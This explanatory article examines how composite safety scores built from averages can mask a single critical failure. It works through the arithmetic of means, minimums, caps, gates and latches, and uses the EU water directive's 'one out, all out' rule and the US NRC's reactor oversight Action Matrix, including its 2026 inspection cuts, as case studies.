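# Composite safety indicators and overrides for critical breaches

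## How a good average can hide a critical failure

A composite safety indicator combines many measurements of an organisation, plant or system's safety into a single number, grade, colour or star rating. Regulators use these scores to decide where to look harder, companies use them to judge managers, and members of the public use them to choose a hospital or a car. Most of the scores are averages, and an average can stay high when one component falls sharply. If that component measures something that prevents a disaster, the high average reassures people who ought to be worried. Nuclear regulators and operators, aviation bodies, oil and gas companies, hospital regulators and car testers have therefore developed rules that let one serious result decide or limit the overall score. The people who grade AI companies and set danger thresholds for AI models now face the same design problem.

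### The basic terms

An *indicator* is a quantity that people measure to judge how safe something is. Leading indicators measure conditions that precede harm, such as overdue maintenance, while lagging indicators count harm that has occurred, such as injuries.

A hypothetical industrial plant has six leading indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. Five of them (training, emergency drills, housekeeping, on-time maintenance and near-miss follow-up) are at 95. The sixth, the percentage of emergency shut-off valves that closed when engineers tested them, is at 10.

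A *composite score* is one number, grade or colour computed from several indicators. An indicator's *weight* is the share it contributes to the score. *Compensation* occurs when good results on some indicators offset bad results on others, as the drills and housekeeping can for the valves here. A *threshold* is the value at which an indicator changes category or triggers an action. Suppose the plant's regulator colours scores of 80 and above green, scores from 50 up to 80 amber, and lower scores red. A *critical breach* is a single result serious enough to require action whatever the other indicators show, and nine in ten emergency valves failing to close could reasonably count as one.

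The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the standard guide to building such scores, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It is about ranking countries, but the arithmetic is the same for plants. The handbook lists as one drawback of composites that they "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if the construction is not transparent. Transparency doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reader who knows the formula but sees only the plant's score still learns nothing about the valves.

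### Three formulas and how much each forgives

Call the indicator values x₁ to xₙ and the weights w₁ to wₙ, where the weights add up to 1. The three usual ways to combine them are:

- weighted arithmetic mean: A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
- weighted geometric mean: G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- minimum: M = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With equal weights, the plant's arithmetic mean is (5 × 95 + 10) / 6 = 80.8, which is green. Its geometric mean is about 65, which is amber. Its minimum is 10, which is well within the red range. The data are the same in all three cases, so the difference in colour comes from the formula.

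The arithmetic mean lets gains on some indicators fully compensate for losses on others at a constant rate. Under equal weights, a one-point gain on any indicator offsets a one-point loss on another, however low the second has fallen. If the plant's valve score fell from 10 to 0, meaning that none of the valves closed at all, raising the other five indicators from 95 to 97 would keep the overall score at 80.8.

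The geometric mean also lets strong indicators compensate for a weak one, but less and less as the weak one falls. A drop from 10 to 9 on the valves is enough to cancel the same rise from 95 to 97 on the other five, and a drop to 0 makes the whole score 0. The OECD handbook compares two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Their arithmetic means are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The first country also has a stronger incentive to improve its weak indicators, because one extra point on any of them raises its geometric mean by 19%, while an extra point raises the second country's by only 4%. However, how much the geometric mean penalizes a low score depends on where the scale starts. If the plant's regulator had marked everything from 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, the same results would give a geometric mean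 equivalent to 77 on the old scale, and much of the penalty would be gone. The arithmetic mean, converted back to the old scale, would not change.

Using the lowest indicator score as the composite prevents good results from offsetting bad ones. It also ignores every result except the worst, so a plant with one indicator at 10 and five higher gets the same score as a plant with all six at 10.

Both means become less sensitive to a single failure as the number of indicators grows. A fall of 85 points on one of n equally weighted indicators lowers the arithmetic mean by 85/n, which is 14.2 points for six indicators and less than one point for a hundred. In the table, the valves stay at 10 and every other indicator stays at 95.

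| Number of indicators | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80.8 | 65.3 | 10 |
| 12 | 87.9 | 78.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 10 |
| 50 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 10 |

With twenty indicators, even the geometric mean is green. A safety department can cause this in good faith by measuring more things, most of which are going well. Each addition makes its one emergency count for less in the average.

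### Why heavier weights do not solve it

Giving the valves more weight would lower the plant's score. If they have weight w and the other indicators share the rest, the plant's arithmetic mean is 95 − 85w. The score leaves the green band if the valves have more than 17.6% of the total weight, which is barely more than their current one-sixth, but it turns red only if they have more than 53%. Only one indicator can have more than half the weight, so no set of weights will work if the plant has two or three possible failures that should each turn the score red on their own.

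The OECD handbook notes that people usually choose weights to express how important each indicator is, but in an arithmetic or geometric mean, the weights determine how much of a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another. In an arithmetic mean, if valves have twice the weight of housekeeping, a two-point gain in housekeeping makes up for a one-point loss in valves. The handbook adds that all weights are value judgements, including equal weights. Equal weighting can also mislead through double counting, since two indicators that track nearly the same thing give that thing a double share. In the handbook's running example, an index of technological achievement, South Korea ranks fifth of 23 countries under equal weights and second under weights that experts derive by comparing the indicators in pairs.

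The arithmetic mean is also a proper summary only if the trade-off between any two indicators does not depend on the levels of the others, a condition decision theorists call preferential independence. The handbook's counterexample is acid pollution, in which several pollutants together damage plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety systems have many such combinations. A failed shut-off valve is much worse in a facility whose gas alarms have also failed, but the arithmetic mean lowers the score by the same amount in either case.

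The OECD handbook recommends neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean when a gain on one dimension should never make up for a loss on another. It turns instead to methods that descend from the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on voting. These methods compare two countries by counting the indicators on which each does better. They are called "non-compensatory" because a large lead on an indicator counts no more than a small one. But they don't help with critical breaches. If the plant above is compared with one that scores 90 on everything, it wins on five indicators out of six, so it ranks higher no matter how few of its valves work. The arithmetic mean correctly ranks the other plant higher.

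Another way to avoid this problem is to add up harms instead of averaging scores. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical report *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021) deals with estimates of how often a reactor core would suffer damage from different causes, such as fires, floods or equipment failures. All the estimates are in events per year, so analysts can add them. If one cause contributes 1 in 10,000 per year and another 1 in 10 million, the total is 1.001 in 10,000. The large risk dominates the total, and adding a hundred tiny ones would not dilute it, because each can only raise the total.

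This is probably the soundest form of aggregation where it is available, but it needs a common unit and a model that turns each condition into a probability of harm, and few fields have both. It can also distort the picture, because analysts model some hazards realistically and use deliberately pessimistic assumptions for others. The IAEA notes that an overly pessimistic estimate can dominate the total and make hazards modeled realistically look less important than they are.

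### Overrides

An *override* is any rule under which a critical breach sets the composite score, limits it, or is reported separately from it. It adds a condition without changing the weights.

A *worst-of rule* sets the overall result equal to the worst individual result. This is the same as taking the minimum, so the plant scores 10.

A *cap* limits how good the overall result can be after a breach. For example, a rule might say that no plant can score above 50 while any indicator is below 20. The plant with an average of 80.8 would then score 50. Unlike the worst-of rule, a cap keeps some of the information in the other indicators. A plant with five indicators at 30 and the valves at 10 would score its average of 26.7, and so rank below the first plant. But plants in breach all score 50 if their averages are above the cap. If a second indicator at the first plant also dropped to 10, its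 average would fall to 66.7 and its score would still be 50. Someone also has to decide whether 50 is a low enough cap, since it is amber under the regulator's colours and that may not be alarming enough for a plant whose valves do not close.

A *gate* blocks an action until a condition is met. The plant can keep its score of 80.8, but it cannot operate, or its managers cannot collect a bonus, until the emergency valves pass. A *separate flag* reports the breach beside the unchanged composite score, as in "80.8, with a critical breach on emergency valves". This preserves the most information but relies on the reader to look at both the score and the flag.

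A *latch* keeps a breach in force until someone verifies the repair, even if the indicator recovers. Without one, the plant could retest its valves on a good day, record a 95 and return to a clean score even though nobody had found out why the valves stuck. A latch can be added to any of the other overrides.

### The cost: false alarms

Overrides make the overall result depend on single measurements, and single measurements are sometimes wrong. Suppose each of n indicators has a probability a of showing a critical breach when there is none, and suppose these errors are independent. The chance that all n stay quiet is (1 − a)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

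1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With 20 indicators and a false-alarm rate of 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so a perfectly safe plant would fail its assessment about two times in three. Cutting the rate to 1% lowers the chance to 18%, which is still a lot if failing the assessment means shutting the plant. For the six-indicator plant, the chances are 26% and 6%. If the errors tend to occur together, for instance because one faulty sensor feeds several indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than the formula gives.

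Adding indicators makes an average steadier because independent errors partly cancel. The minimum, however, tends to fall as indicators are added, since more readings give more chance that one will be too low by error. If six indicators each have a true value of 80 and a typical measurement error (standard deviation) of 5 points, their average will be close to 80, but their minimum will be about 74. With twenty indicators, the minimum will be about 71.

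The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated false-alarm rate by the number of indicators, so keeping the overall rate near 5% with 20 indicators means allowing each one only 0.25%. But a stricter test also misses more real breaches. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, a breach that a test would catch 80% of the time at the 5% level is caught only about 37% of the time at 0.25%. For emergency valves, the harm from those extra missed breaches probably outweighs the benefit of fewer false alarms. Better measurements, or a quick second test before the override takes effect, would reduce false alarms without missing as many breaches.

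### "One out, all out"

The longest-running argument over a worst-of rule has been in European water policy. The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), usually called the Water Framework Directive, requires member states to classify rivers, lakes and coastal waters by what lives in them and by their physical and chemical condition. For rivers, the biological elements are water plants, bottom-dwelling invertebrates and fish. Ecological status is classed as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. A water body that misses any one of the ecological or chemical standards is not in good status. The EEB (2023), a network of environmental groups, explains that this principle is called "one out, all out".

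The directive itself requires only the lower of the biological and physico-chemical results, and does not specify how to combine several biological elements into one result. Official guidance from 2005 recommended the worst-of rule for that step too. Many ecologists objected that the outcome was stricter than seemed reasonable, especially where the data were poor.

Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015) tested the objection in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes*. They took five biological measures (floating algae, attached algae, larger plants, invertebrates and fish) from ten lakes in one Polish river catchment, and simulated 10,000 new samples of each measure in each lake under different levels of uncertainty. They then classified the lakes under four rules: the worst measure ("one out, all out"), the worst measure after dropping the least reliable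 one, a plain average of the classes, and an average that gave the least reliable measure less weight. Under "one out, all out", the errors leaned towards classes that were too bad, and this bias grew faster with uncertainty than under the other rules, as the false-alarm formula would predict. Ten lakes in one catchment is a small sample, but the mechanism is not specific to Poland. Because of such errors, a government may pay to restore a lake that doesn't need it.

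Strictness also hides partial progress. If four of a river's five failing elements are repaired but the fifth is as bad as before, the river keeps its old class. The directive's deadline is 2027, but only 39.6% of EU surface waters had good ecological status in 2021, according to the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface waters*. That percentage doesn't show how many of the remaining waters fail on one element and how many fail on all of them.

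The defenders base their reply on the precautionary principle, which the directive adopts. They argue that if one component of an ecosystem is in trouble, something is wrong with the whole. Moe and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that averaging carries a higher risk of leaving the most sensitive element, and therefore the whole ecosystem, unprotected, and that someone has to choose the weights by judgement. They still recommend that future guidance consider alternatives. These alternatives can err in either direction, and a lake wrongly classed as good may keep deteriorating with no one obliged to act.

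Ellis (2007) gives a more useful reply in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, which separates the cases where averaging is right from those where it is wrong. Ellis, a statistician, was advising British environmental regulators on this choice. If several elements all respond to the same pressure, such as fertiliser running off fields, it makes sense to pool them as repeated readings of one thing. Under the standard method, two elements that each fall 1.5 standard errors below the pass mark combine to 2.1 standard errors, which is conclusive at the usual 95% level, although neither result is conclusive alone. If the elements respond to different pressures, the worst result should decide the classification, because healthy fish are no evidence about the pressure that is killing the plants. Ellis first proposed pooling within each pressure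 and taking the worst result across pressures. The regulators' advisers concluded that in practice the elements would virtually always reflect different pressures, at least to some extent, and settled on taking the worst result across all elements, known as "one out, all out". They knew that every extra element raised the risk of a false alarm, and left open whether to apply Bonferroni's correction.

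Ellis distinguishes three stances a regulator can take toward sampling error. Under "face value" the regulator ignores it. Under "benefit of doubt" a site may look somewhat worse than the standard before it fails, and under "fail-safe" it must look somewhat better than the standard before it passes. The advisers chose benefit of doubt, and most assessments required at least 95% confidence before declaring a failure. In one of Ellis's illustrations, a site does not fail under a 95% requirement even though the data give 70% confidence that it is below good status. This may be defensible for a river, because a wrong verdict can misdirect clean-up money and the river can be sampled again next year. The plant with the emergency valves needs the fail-safe stance, because an accident could happen before the next reading.

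## US nuclear regulation: colour thresholds and the Action Matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the country's commercial power reactors without giving any of them an overall score. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, NRC staff assign one of four colours to each piece of evidence about a plant. They then look up the combination of colours in a table, the Action Matrix, to see how closely the agency should inspect the plant and how senior the officials dealing with it should be. A single bad colour can move a plant to a worse column, and good colours do not offset it.

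The process replaced a set of grades called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (a licensee is the company licensed to run a plant). Staff graded each plant in broad areas such as "plant support", with 1 the best grade. The agency's senior managers also met to decide which plants were superior, which were declining and which belonged on a watch list. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations and its most senior staff official, recalls in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that people saw the grades as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. Senior managers still meet each year about the worst performers, but they now check that the agency's response to each plant is adequate rather than judging the plant itself.

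### What gets a colour

The NRC divides safety into seven "cornerstones", which it groups into three strategic performance areas:

- Reactor safety has four cornerstones: initiating events (upsets that could start an accident), mitigating systems (the equipment that responds to one), barrier integrity (the fuel cladding, cooling system and containment that hold radioactive material in) and emergency preparedness.
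- Radiation safety has two: the protection of workers and the protection of the public.
- Safeguards has one: physical protection against sabotage and intruders.

Operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns ("scrams") per 7,000 hours of operation. NRC inspectors report findings, each describing something the operator did wrong, and agency staff rate how much it mattered for safety. Indicators and findings use the same colour scale: Green means very low safety significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), the designers wanted a crossed threshold to have a similar meaning whether it came from an indicator or an inspection. This similarity allows the agency to combine the two without choosing weights.

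The indicators would miss too much on their own, because they generally count events without measuring how severe each one was. A radiation dose slightly over a worker's limit adds one to the count, and so does a dose far over it. Inspectors can rate the larger dose by its severity.

### Where the thresholds come from

NRC staff set the boundary between Green and White using charts from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, that showed the highest value each plant had recorded on each indicator. For each indicator, the staff chose a round number (no more than two significant figures) that would have put about 95% of the plants in Green.

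The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) rejects the more familiar method of setting the threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations, because the worst performers would raise the threshold in their own favour. If nineteen plants each had two unplanned shutdowns in a year and a twentieth had 20, the mean would be 2.9 and the standard deviation about 3.9. The threshold would then be about 11, and a plant with ten shutdowns would be Green despite having five times the normal number. If the twentieth plant had 40 shutdowns instead, the threshold would rise above 20. Under the 95% rule, the threshold stays just above two in both cases because it depends on how many plants exceed it, not by how much.

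A percentile shows that a result is unusual but doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The staff therefore tested the Green/White thresholds in computer models of individual plants, and found that running at the threshold would raise a plant's core damage frequency by less than 1 in 100,000 per year. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage a reactor's core.

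Whites have become rare because operators' performance has improved while the thresholds have stayed fixed. Of the 95 reactors in the process in 2025, 90 finished in the best column and five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. If performance had stayed the same, with twelve independent indicators each putting 5% of plants outside Green, about 46% of plants would have at least one White, by the false-alarm formula given earlier. The agency could also tolerate a sensitive threshold in the early years, since a single White usually leads to an extra inspection and not a shutdown.

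The next two thresholds are based on risk. The White/Yellow threshold is the indicator value that would raise core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) per reactor year, and the Yellow/Red threshold is the value that would raise it by 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000). Analysts found these values by worsening the corresponding input in a plant model and calculating the change in core damage frequency. If each extra shutdown per year added 2 × 10⁻⁶, five extra shutdowns would reach Yellow and fifty would reach Red. The NRC and its contractors ran seven simplified models of their own and six built by operators, and the Nuclear Energy Institute provided results from twelve more. For some indicators, even a large change barely affected core damage frequency, so staff had to find another basis for the threshold.

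The figure of 10⁻⁵ was already in use in Regulatory Guide 1.174, an NRC guide on changes to a plant's licensed design, which allowed risk increases between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ under certain conditions but not larger ones. Those limits were for permanent changes, whereas bad performance may be temporary. The staff argued that uncorrected bad performance would raise the risk permanently, so the same limit should apply. They chose 10⁻⁴ as the threshold for "truly unacceptable" performance but conceded that no regulation defined unacceptable risk numerically. If all 95 US reactors were exactly at the Yellow/Red threshold, the country could expect about one extra core damage accident per century. At the White/Yellow threshold, it could expect about one per thousand years.

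The agency set the Green/White threshold with enough room for random variation between plants, which in Ellis's terms gives operators some benefit of the doubt. It made no such allowance at the White/Yellow threshold, so a plant can turn Yellow partly through bad luck. Agency staff accepted this because the colour indicates performance and does not by itself prove that the operator broke a rule.

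Several indicators have no Red band, for different reasons:

- Unplanned power changes and failures of safety systems to function have neither a Yellow nor a Red band, because the staff could not tie them directly to risk data. The agency keeps them because they have tracked plant performance well in the past and tend to worsen before the more risk-significant indicators do.
- Radioactivity in the reactor's coolant and leakage of the coolant have no Red band because a plant's technical specifications already require it to shut down soon after it exceeds their limits. A gate therefore operates outside the colour scheme.
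- The indicators for emergency preparedness and radiation protection have none because no risk calculation showed that a particular level of poor performance should force a shutdown. The agency relies on operators and closer NRC attention to stop a decline, with orders available if those fail.

Inspectors can issue a Red finding even in areas where the indicator goes no higher than Yellow or White, so the missing bands matter less than they would if indicators were the only evidence.

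The NRC tested the first indicators on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already rated as superior, average, declining or worthy of the watch list. The indicators generally separated the best plants from the worst but did less well with those in the middle. Some plants were on the watch list because of design problems and other issues that no indicator measured. In a separate test of the indicator for radioactive releases, none of the plants that staff considered good turned White, but only four of the eleven they considered poor did. The NRC expects some serious events to occur with little or no warning from the indicators. The "average" group in the first test included Davis-Besse, where inspectors later found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel.

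### The five columns

Staff combine the colours in the Action Matrix. In the table below, a "degraded cornerstone" is a cornerstone with one Yellow or at least three Whites at the same time.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All inputs are Green | Carries out only the routine "baseline" inspections |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or two Whites in a strategic performance area | Adds an inspection of the operator's diagnosis and repairs |
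| 3. Degraded Performance | One degraded cornerstone, or three Whites in one strategic performance area | Adds a broader inspection and checks independently how far the problem extends |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | One Red, two or more Yellows, two or more degraded cornerstones, or a cornerstone that stays degraded for more than five quarters with an additional White | Inspects the breadth and depth of the problems, records the operator's commitments in a formal letter, and considers orders |
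| 5. Unacceptable Performance | NRC managers no longer have reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Orders the plant to shut down |

In Column 1, the operator finds and fixes its own problems, and NRC inspectors periodically check that it does. The matrix is based on the idea that an operator should be able to manage small deficiencies without the regulator stepping in.

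In Column 2, the operator must work out what caused the White result, and inspectors review whether the proposed fix will prevent a recurrence. The agency treats these problems as probably isolated. A branch chief or division director deals with the operator, and the required meeting can be a conference call.

Column 3 covers problems that look more substantial. The operator must examine whether several deficiencies share a cause and whether its safety culture contributed to them. If NRC inspectors find a cultural cause that the operator missed, they may ask for an independent assessment. The regional administrator, who heads an NRC regional office, normally takes over the discussions. If a plant stays in this column for three years, its operator may have to explain itself to the commissioners who run the NRC.

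Column 4 is for problems that the NRC considers systemic. The NRC expects the operator to pay for a third-party assessment of its safety culture and to meet the commissioners, normally within six months. The only formal action NRC staff must take is issuing the letter that records the operator's commitments. They should consider stronger steps, including a shutdown order, but can decide against them. A plant in Column 4 may therefore keep running even though the NRC has concluded that its safety performance has degraded significantly.

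Column 5 is the only column in which a plant may not operate. The NRC normally expects a plant to pass through Column 4 and its large inspection first, but does not require this. Plants that have already shut down with serious problems follow a separate track, in which an NRC panel takes over their supervision and decides what they must do before restarting.

### Three plants in the matrix

Three hypothetical plants each have twenty inputs. The first has two Whites and eighteen Greens, the second has one Yellow and nineteen Greens, and the third has one Red and nineteen Greens.

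If a regulator scored Green as 100, White as 67, Yellow as 33 and Red as 0 and took the plain average, the plants would score 96.7, 96.7 and 95. Those scores are too close to justify sending a large team of inspectors to the third plant and only a modest follow-up to the first.

The Action Matrix puts the plant with two Whites in Column 2, even if both are in the same cornerstone. In that case the operator must also look for a common cause. The plant with one Yellow goes to Column 3. If the Yellow stays open for more than five consecutive quarters and a White opens alongside it in any cornerstone, the plant goes to Column 4. The plant with one Red goes straight to Column 4, despite its nineteen Greens.

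The Action Matrix applies a worst-of rule but also accounts for accumulation. A plant's worst colour determines the best column it can be placed in, and several lesser problems together can put it in a worse one.

The accumulation rule adds up Whites within a cornerstone or a strategic performance area, but not across areas. As the criteria are written, a plant could have two Whites in reactor safety, two in radiation safety and two in safeguards and still be in Column 2, while a plant with three in reactor safety would be in Column 3. The designers wanted to identify concentrated problems, but six scattered ones could also be a sign of bad management.

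### How many Whites make a Yellow?

When the process started, two Whites in the same cornerstone counted as much as one Yellow. In 2003 the commissioners asked staff whether the number should be three, and the staff opposed the change. In 2015 the staff reviewed the question again and supported it. Nobody had documented a technical basis for the original equivalence. The staff used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident, and a review of past supplemental inspections. Both supported three Whites as the closer match to one Yellow. The commissioners approved the change in December 2015.

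A simple example shows why the answer might be three. If each White adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the yearly core damage frequency, two add 6 × 10⁻⁶, while three add 9 × 10⁻⁶ and come close to the Yellow threshold of 10⁻⁵. But two larger Whites of 9 × 10⁻⁶ each would add 18 × 10⁻⁶, well above the threshold, and still leave the plant in Column 2. Adding the risks directly, as the IAEA describes, would avoid this problem, but the NRC can't do that across all seven cornerstones because it has no common risk calculation for, say, emergency drills and radiation doses. It counts colours instead, which is cruder but works for all seven.

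In 2014 NRC staff increased how long a cornerstone must stay degraded before it can move a plant into Column 4, from more than four quarters to more than five. Regional offices had struggled to finish their Column 3 inspections in time and wanted more flexibility in scheduling. A plant's column therefore depends slightly on how soon inspectors can visit.

### How a breach ends

Until 2023, an indicator could return to Green before anyone had established what went wrong. Many indicators cover a fixed period, so an old event eventually drops out of the calculation even if the operator has fixed nothing. The plant still had to stay in its higher column until it passed the supplemental inspection, so it could be in Column 2 or 3 with no active problem on its record. But the recovered indicator no longer counted towards moving the plant to a worse column if new problems appeared.

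In March 2023 the commissioners approved a procedure that lets NRC staff open a "parallel finding" of the same colour when an indicator turns White, Yellow or Red. The finding remains in force until the operator satisfies all the objectives of the supplemental inspection, even if the indicator has returned to Green. For example, if an indicator turns White in the second quarter, returns to Green in the third, and inspectors successfully complete their work in the fourth, the plant stays in Column 2 until the inspectors hold their closing meeting. If a second and third White had opened in the same cornerstone before that meeting, all three would have counted together and moved the plant to Column 3.

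The same decision made the rule for inspection findings more lenient. Findings had previously stayed open for at least four quarters, partly so that they could accumulate with later ones. They now close as soon as the operator passes the supplemental inspection. The agency reasonably wanted to encourage operators to prepare for these inspections quickly, but a finding that closes within six months has less time to overlap with the next one. Under the old rule, a plant with a new White finding in the same cornerstone every five months would have had three open at once and moved to Column 3. If each finding now closes within six months, the plant never has more than two open at once and stays in Column 2.

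If the operator passes the supplemental inspection while the indicator is still White, the indicator stops counting in the Action Matrix, but the NRC continues to publish it as White. The public website can therefore show a White indicator at a plant in Column 1. A plant in Column 4 may have no open findings but must stay there until inspectors confirm that it has met the conditions in its commitment letter. The NRC adds a note to the website to explain why such a plant is still in Column 4. The agency does not publish sensitive details of security problems.

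### Double counting and other exceptions

A single failure can turn an indicator White and also lead to a White finding. Counting both could move a plant towards Column 3 because of one event, so the NRC's staff manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, forbids this when the two have the same underlying cause. Staff remove the event from the indicator and recalculate it. If the indicator is still White, both inputs count; otherwise, only one does. Where staff can choose which input to leave out, they must make the choice that puts the plant in the worse column. The rule does not apply between two indicators, so one equipment failure that turns both White counts twice. The rule handles double counting more carefully than lowering the weights of overlapping indicators would, because it deals with actual overlaps as they occur.

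Operators also get an exemption for "old design issues". These are past mistakes in engineering calculations, procedures or installation that the operator finds through a voluntary review, fixes within a reasonable time, and would probably not have found through routine checks. The mistake must also not reflect a current weakness in how the plant works. Such a finding keeps its colour on the website and still leads to a supplemental inspection, but it doesn't affect the plant's column. Even a Red finding gets the inspection normally used for Column 3. The exemption gives operators a reason to look for hidden defects before the equipment is needed, but it also means that a plant's column may not reflect a defect rated as serious.

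Problems with an organisation's general habits do not by themselves change a plant's column in the Action Matrix. When six findings in a year share the same weakness in human performance or in how the operator deals with known problems, the NRC identifies a "cross-cutting theme". If the theme appears in three consecutive assessments, the agency opens a formal issue and follows it up. The agency expanded this part of the process after Davis-Besse. A 2014 staff review found that these formal issues were not a precursor of declining performance, and the agency raised the number of findings needed for a theme from four to six.

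NRC staff can also do more or less than the matrix prescribes. The executive director for operations must approve each deviation and inform the commissioners. The agency publishes the reasons, and staff must then consider whether the rules need to change. A deviation can change the agency's response to a plant but not the plant's column, so officials who think a Red overstates the problem have to defend a weaker response in public while the plant stays in Column 4.

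Column 5, which means shutdown, is a different kind of exception because no combination of colours, even several Reds, leads to it automatically. After the designers tried and failed to find objective criteria for unacceptable performance, the NRC concluded that the decision "must remain a subjective decision by senior Agency management". Its examples of unacceptable performance include multiple significant violations, repeated failures to correct serious problems, and a loss of confidence that the operator can run the plant within its approved design. The process was built to replace subjective grades, but its most drastic decision still depends on judgement. That might be unavoidable, since the evidence for a shutdown is likely to involve combinations of problems that no one listed in advance.

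### The 2026 cuts to inspections

The Action Matrix can only respond to problems that indicators or inspectors have found. In March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest revision of the inspection programme since the process began. They were responding to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the agency to look for improvements in its oversight, and to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

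The NRC (2026) estimated that the changes would reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. A typical site with two reactors required about 2,012 hours a year under the existing programme, so this would leave about 1,250. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the 38% includes reductions made in 2025 and reductions in security inspections that were then only proposed. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead describes a 38% cut in safety inspections and a separate 50% cut in security inspections. The agency's own account of what the figure covers is probably more reliable.

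Inspectors will no longer use separate procedures for flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance effectiveness and plant modifications, and will cover the most important parts of each in other inspections. They will check 12–20 areas for fire hazards, down from 16–24. The agency is also ending its separate procedure for checking the indicators that operators report, and moving parts of it elsewhere. King's paper notes that past checks found few errors, and that very few of those changed a plant's Action Matrix column. Some independent checking is still needed, because operators supply the data that can put them in a worse column.

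The commissioners also changed the test for whether a problem is "more than minor". Inspectors record a problem as a finding only if it passes this test, and the agency expects the change to reduce the number of Green findings. Operators must still correct the problems that inspectors no longer record. A single Green doesn't move a plant in the matrix, but Greens count towards the six findings needed for a cross-cutting theme. Themes will presumably become rarer too, unless the agency lowers that number.

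The case for the cuts is that plant performance has improved over a long period. King reports that the yearly number of "accident sequence precursors" (events or equipment conditions that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage) has fallen by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their rate in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings worse than Green per year was about 70% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, and the average number of indicators worse than Green was 86% lower. Inspection hours, however, were only about 7% lower than in 2000. The staff concluded that oversight had not been reduced in line with the improvement, and that at least two resident inspectors at every site would still be enough to notice trouble early.

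These improvements are real, but some are stronger evidence for fewer inspections than others. The falls in shutdowns and precursors are the most persuasive, because their criteria have hardly changed and they depend less on how much time inspectors spend looking. The decline in findings is weaker evidence. King acknowledges that part of it came from revised security thresholds. Another part came from plant modifications that made equipment failures less risky, which improved safety but doesn't show that operators make fewer mistakes. None of the trends shows how much the inspections themselves contributed to the improvement. Findings will also be harder to interpret from now on, since a further decline could mean that plants are getting better or that inspectors are seeing less.

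In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell voted for the revision but raised the main objections to it. He called the comparison with 2000 somewhat misleading, because inspection hours had peaked at nearly 2,400 per site between 2007 and 2012 and had already fallen considerably. He was also disappointed that the staff had abandoned an overhaul of the performance indicators planned for before the inspection review. The staff dropped it after the industry told them they already had access to the plant data they needed. The agency has therefore reduced inspections without first improving the indicators.

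Crowell disagreed most sharply with the staff's proposal to eliminate a team inspection of how operators find and correct their own problems. The staff proposed this partly because the inspection had produced no White findings in ten years. Crowell replied that this misunderstood the inspection's purpose, which is to check that an operator's system for catching problems works before anything serious happens. The new test for "more than minor" makes that check more important, because many small problems will now appear only in the operator's own records. He cited a dissenting staff view that the two changes together would be a major departure from graduated oversight, with problems going unnoticed until they became serious. He also recalled a lesson of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running, and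 warned that its attention was again shifting to new reactors.

The commissioners accepted part of this. Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, records that they told the staff to keep the team inspection but hold it only every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope. They went further than the staff on engineering, changing a new 175-hour team inspection from annual to once every three years. Crowell had argued that an annual engineering inspection was essential and should not become less frequent before a thorough review of the new programme. The staff will review the programme 24 months after it starts. They must also assess the combined effect of the changes later, and may restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly.

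None of this altered the Action Matrix. King wrote that the proposals concerned only the baseline inspections and the test for recording findings, though further recommendations might follow. The commissioners' decision also leaves the four colours and five columns unchanged. A plant with one Red still goes to Column 4, but the agency will spend fewer hours looking for problems that could result in a Red.

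The NRC also uses colours to rate how well it runs the process. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that 12 of 17 measures were green, two yellow and three red. One red was for completing the baseline inspection programme, which provides most of the evidence about plants that does not come from operators' own reports. The other two were for issuing inspection reports and for ensuring that resident inspectors have experience of different sites, which is meant to keep them objective. One yellow was for the number of fully qualified inspectors and examiners. Aird attributes this yellow and all three reds to the government shutdown late in 2025 and expects all four measures to return to green in 2026. The other yellow was for staffing at plant sites, where seven resident inspectors' offices fell below 90% of their intended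 level, although the result was better than in previous years. Reporting only that 12 of 17 measures were green would not show that the agency had missed its target for completing inspections.

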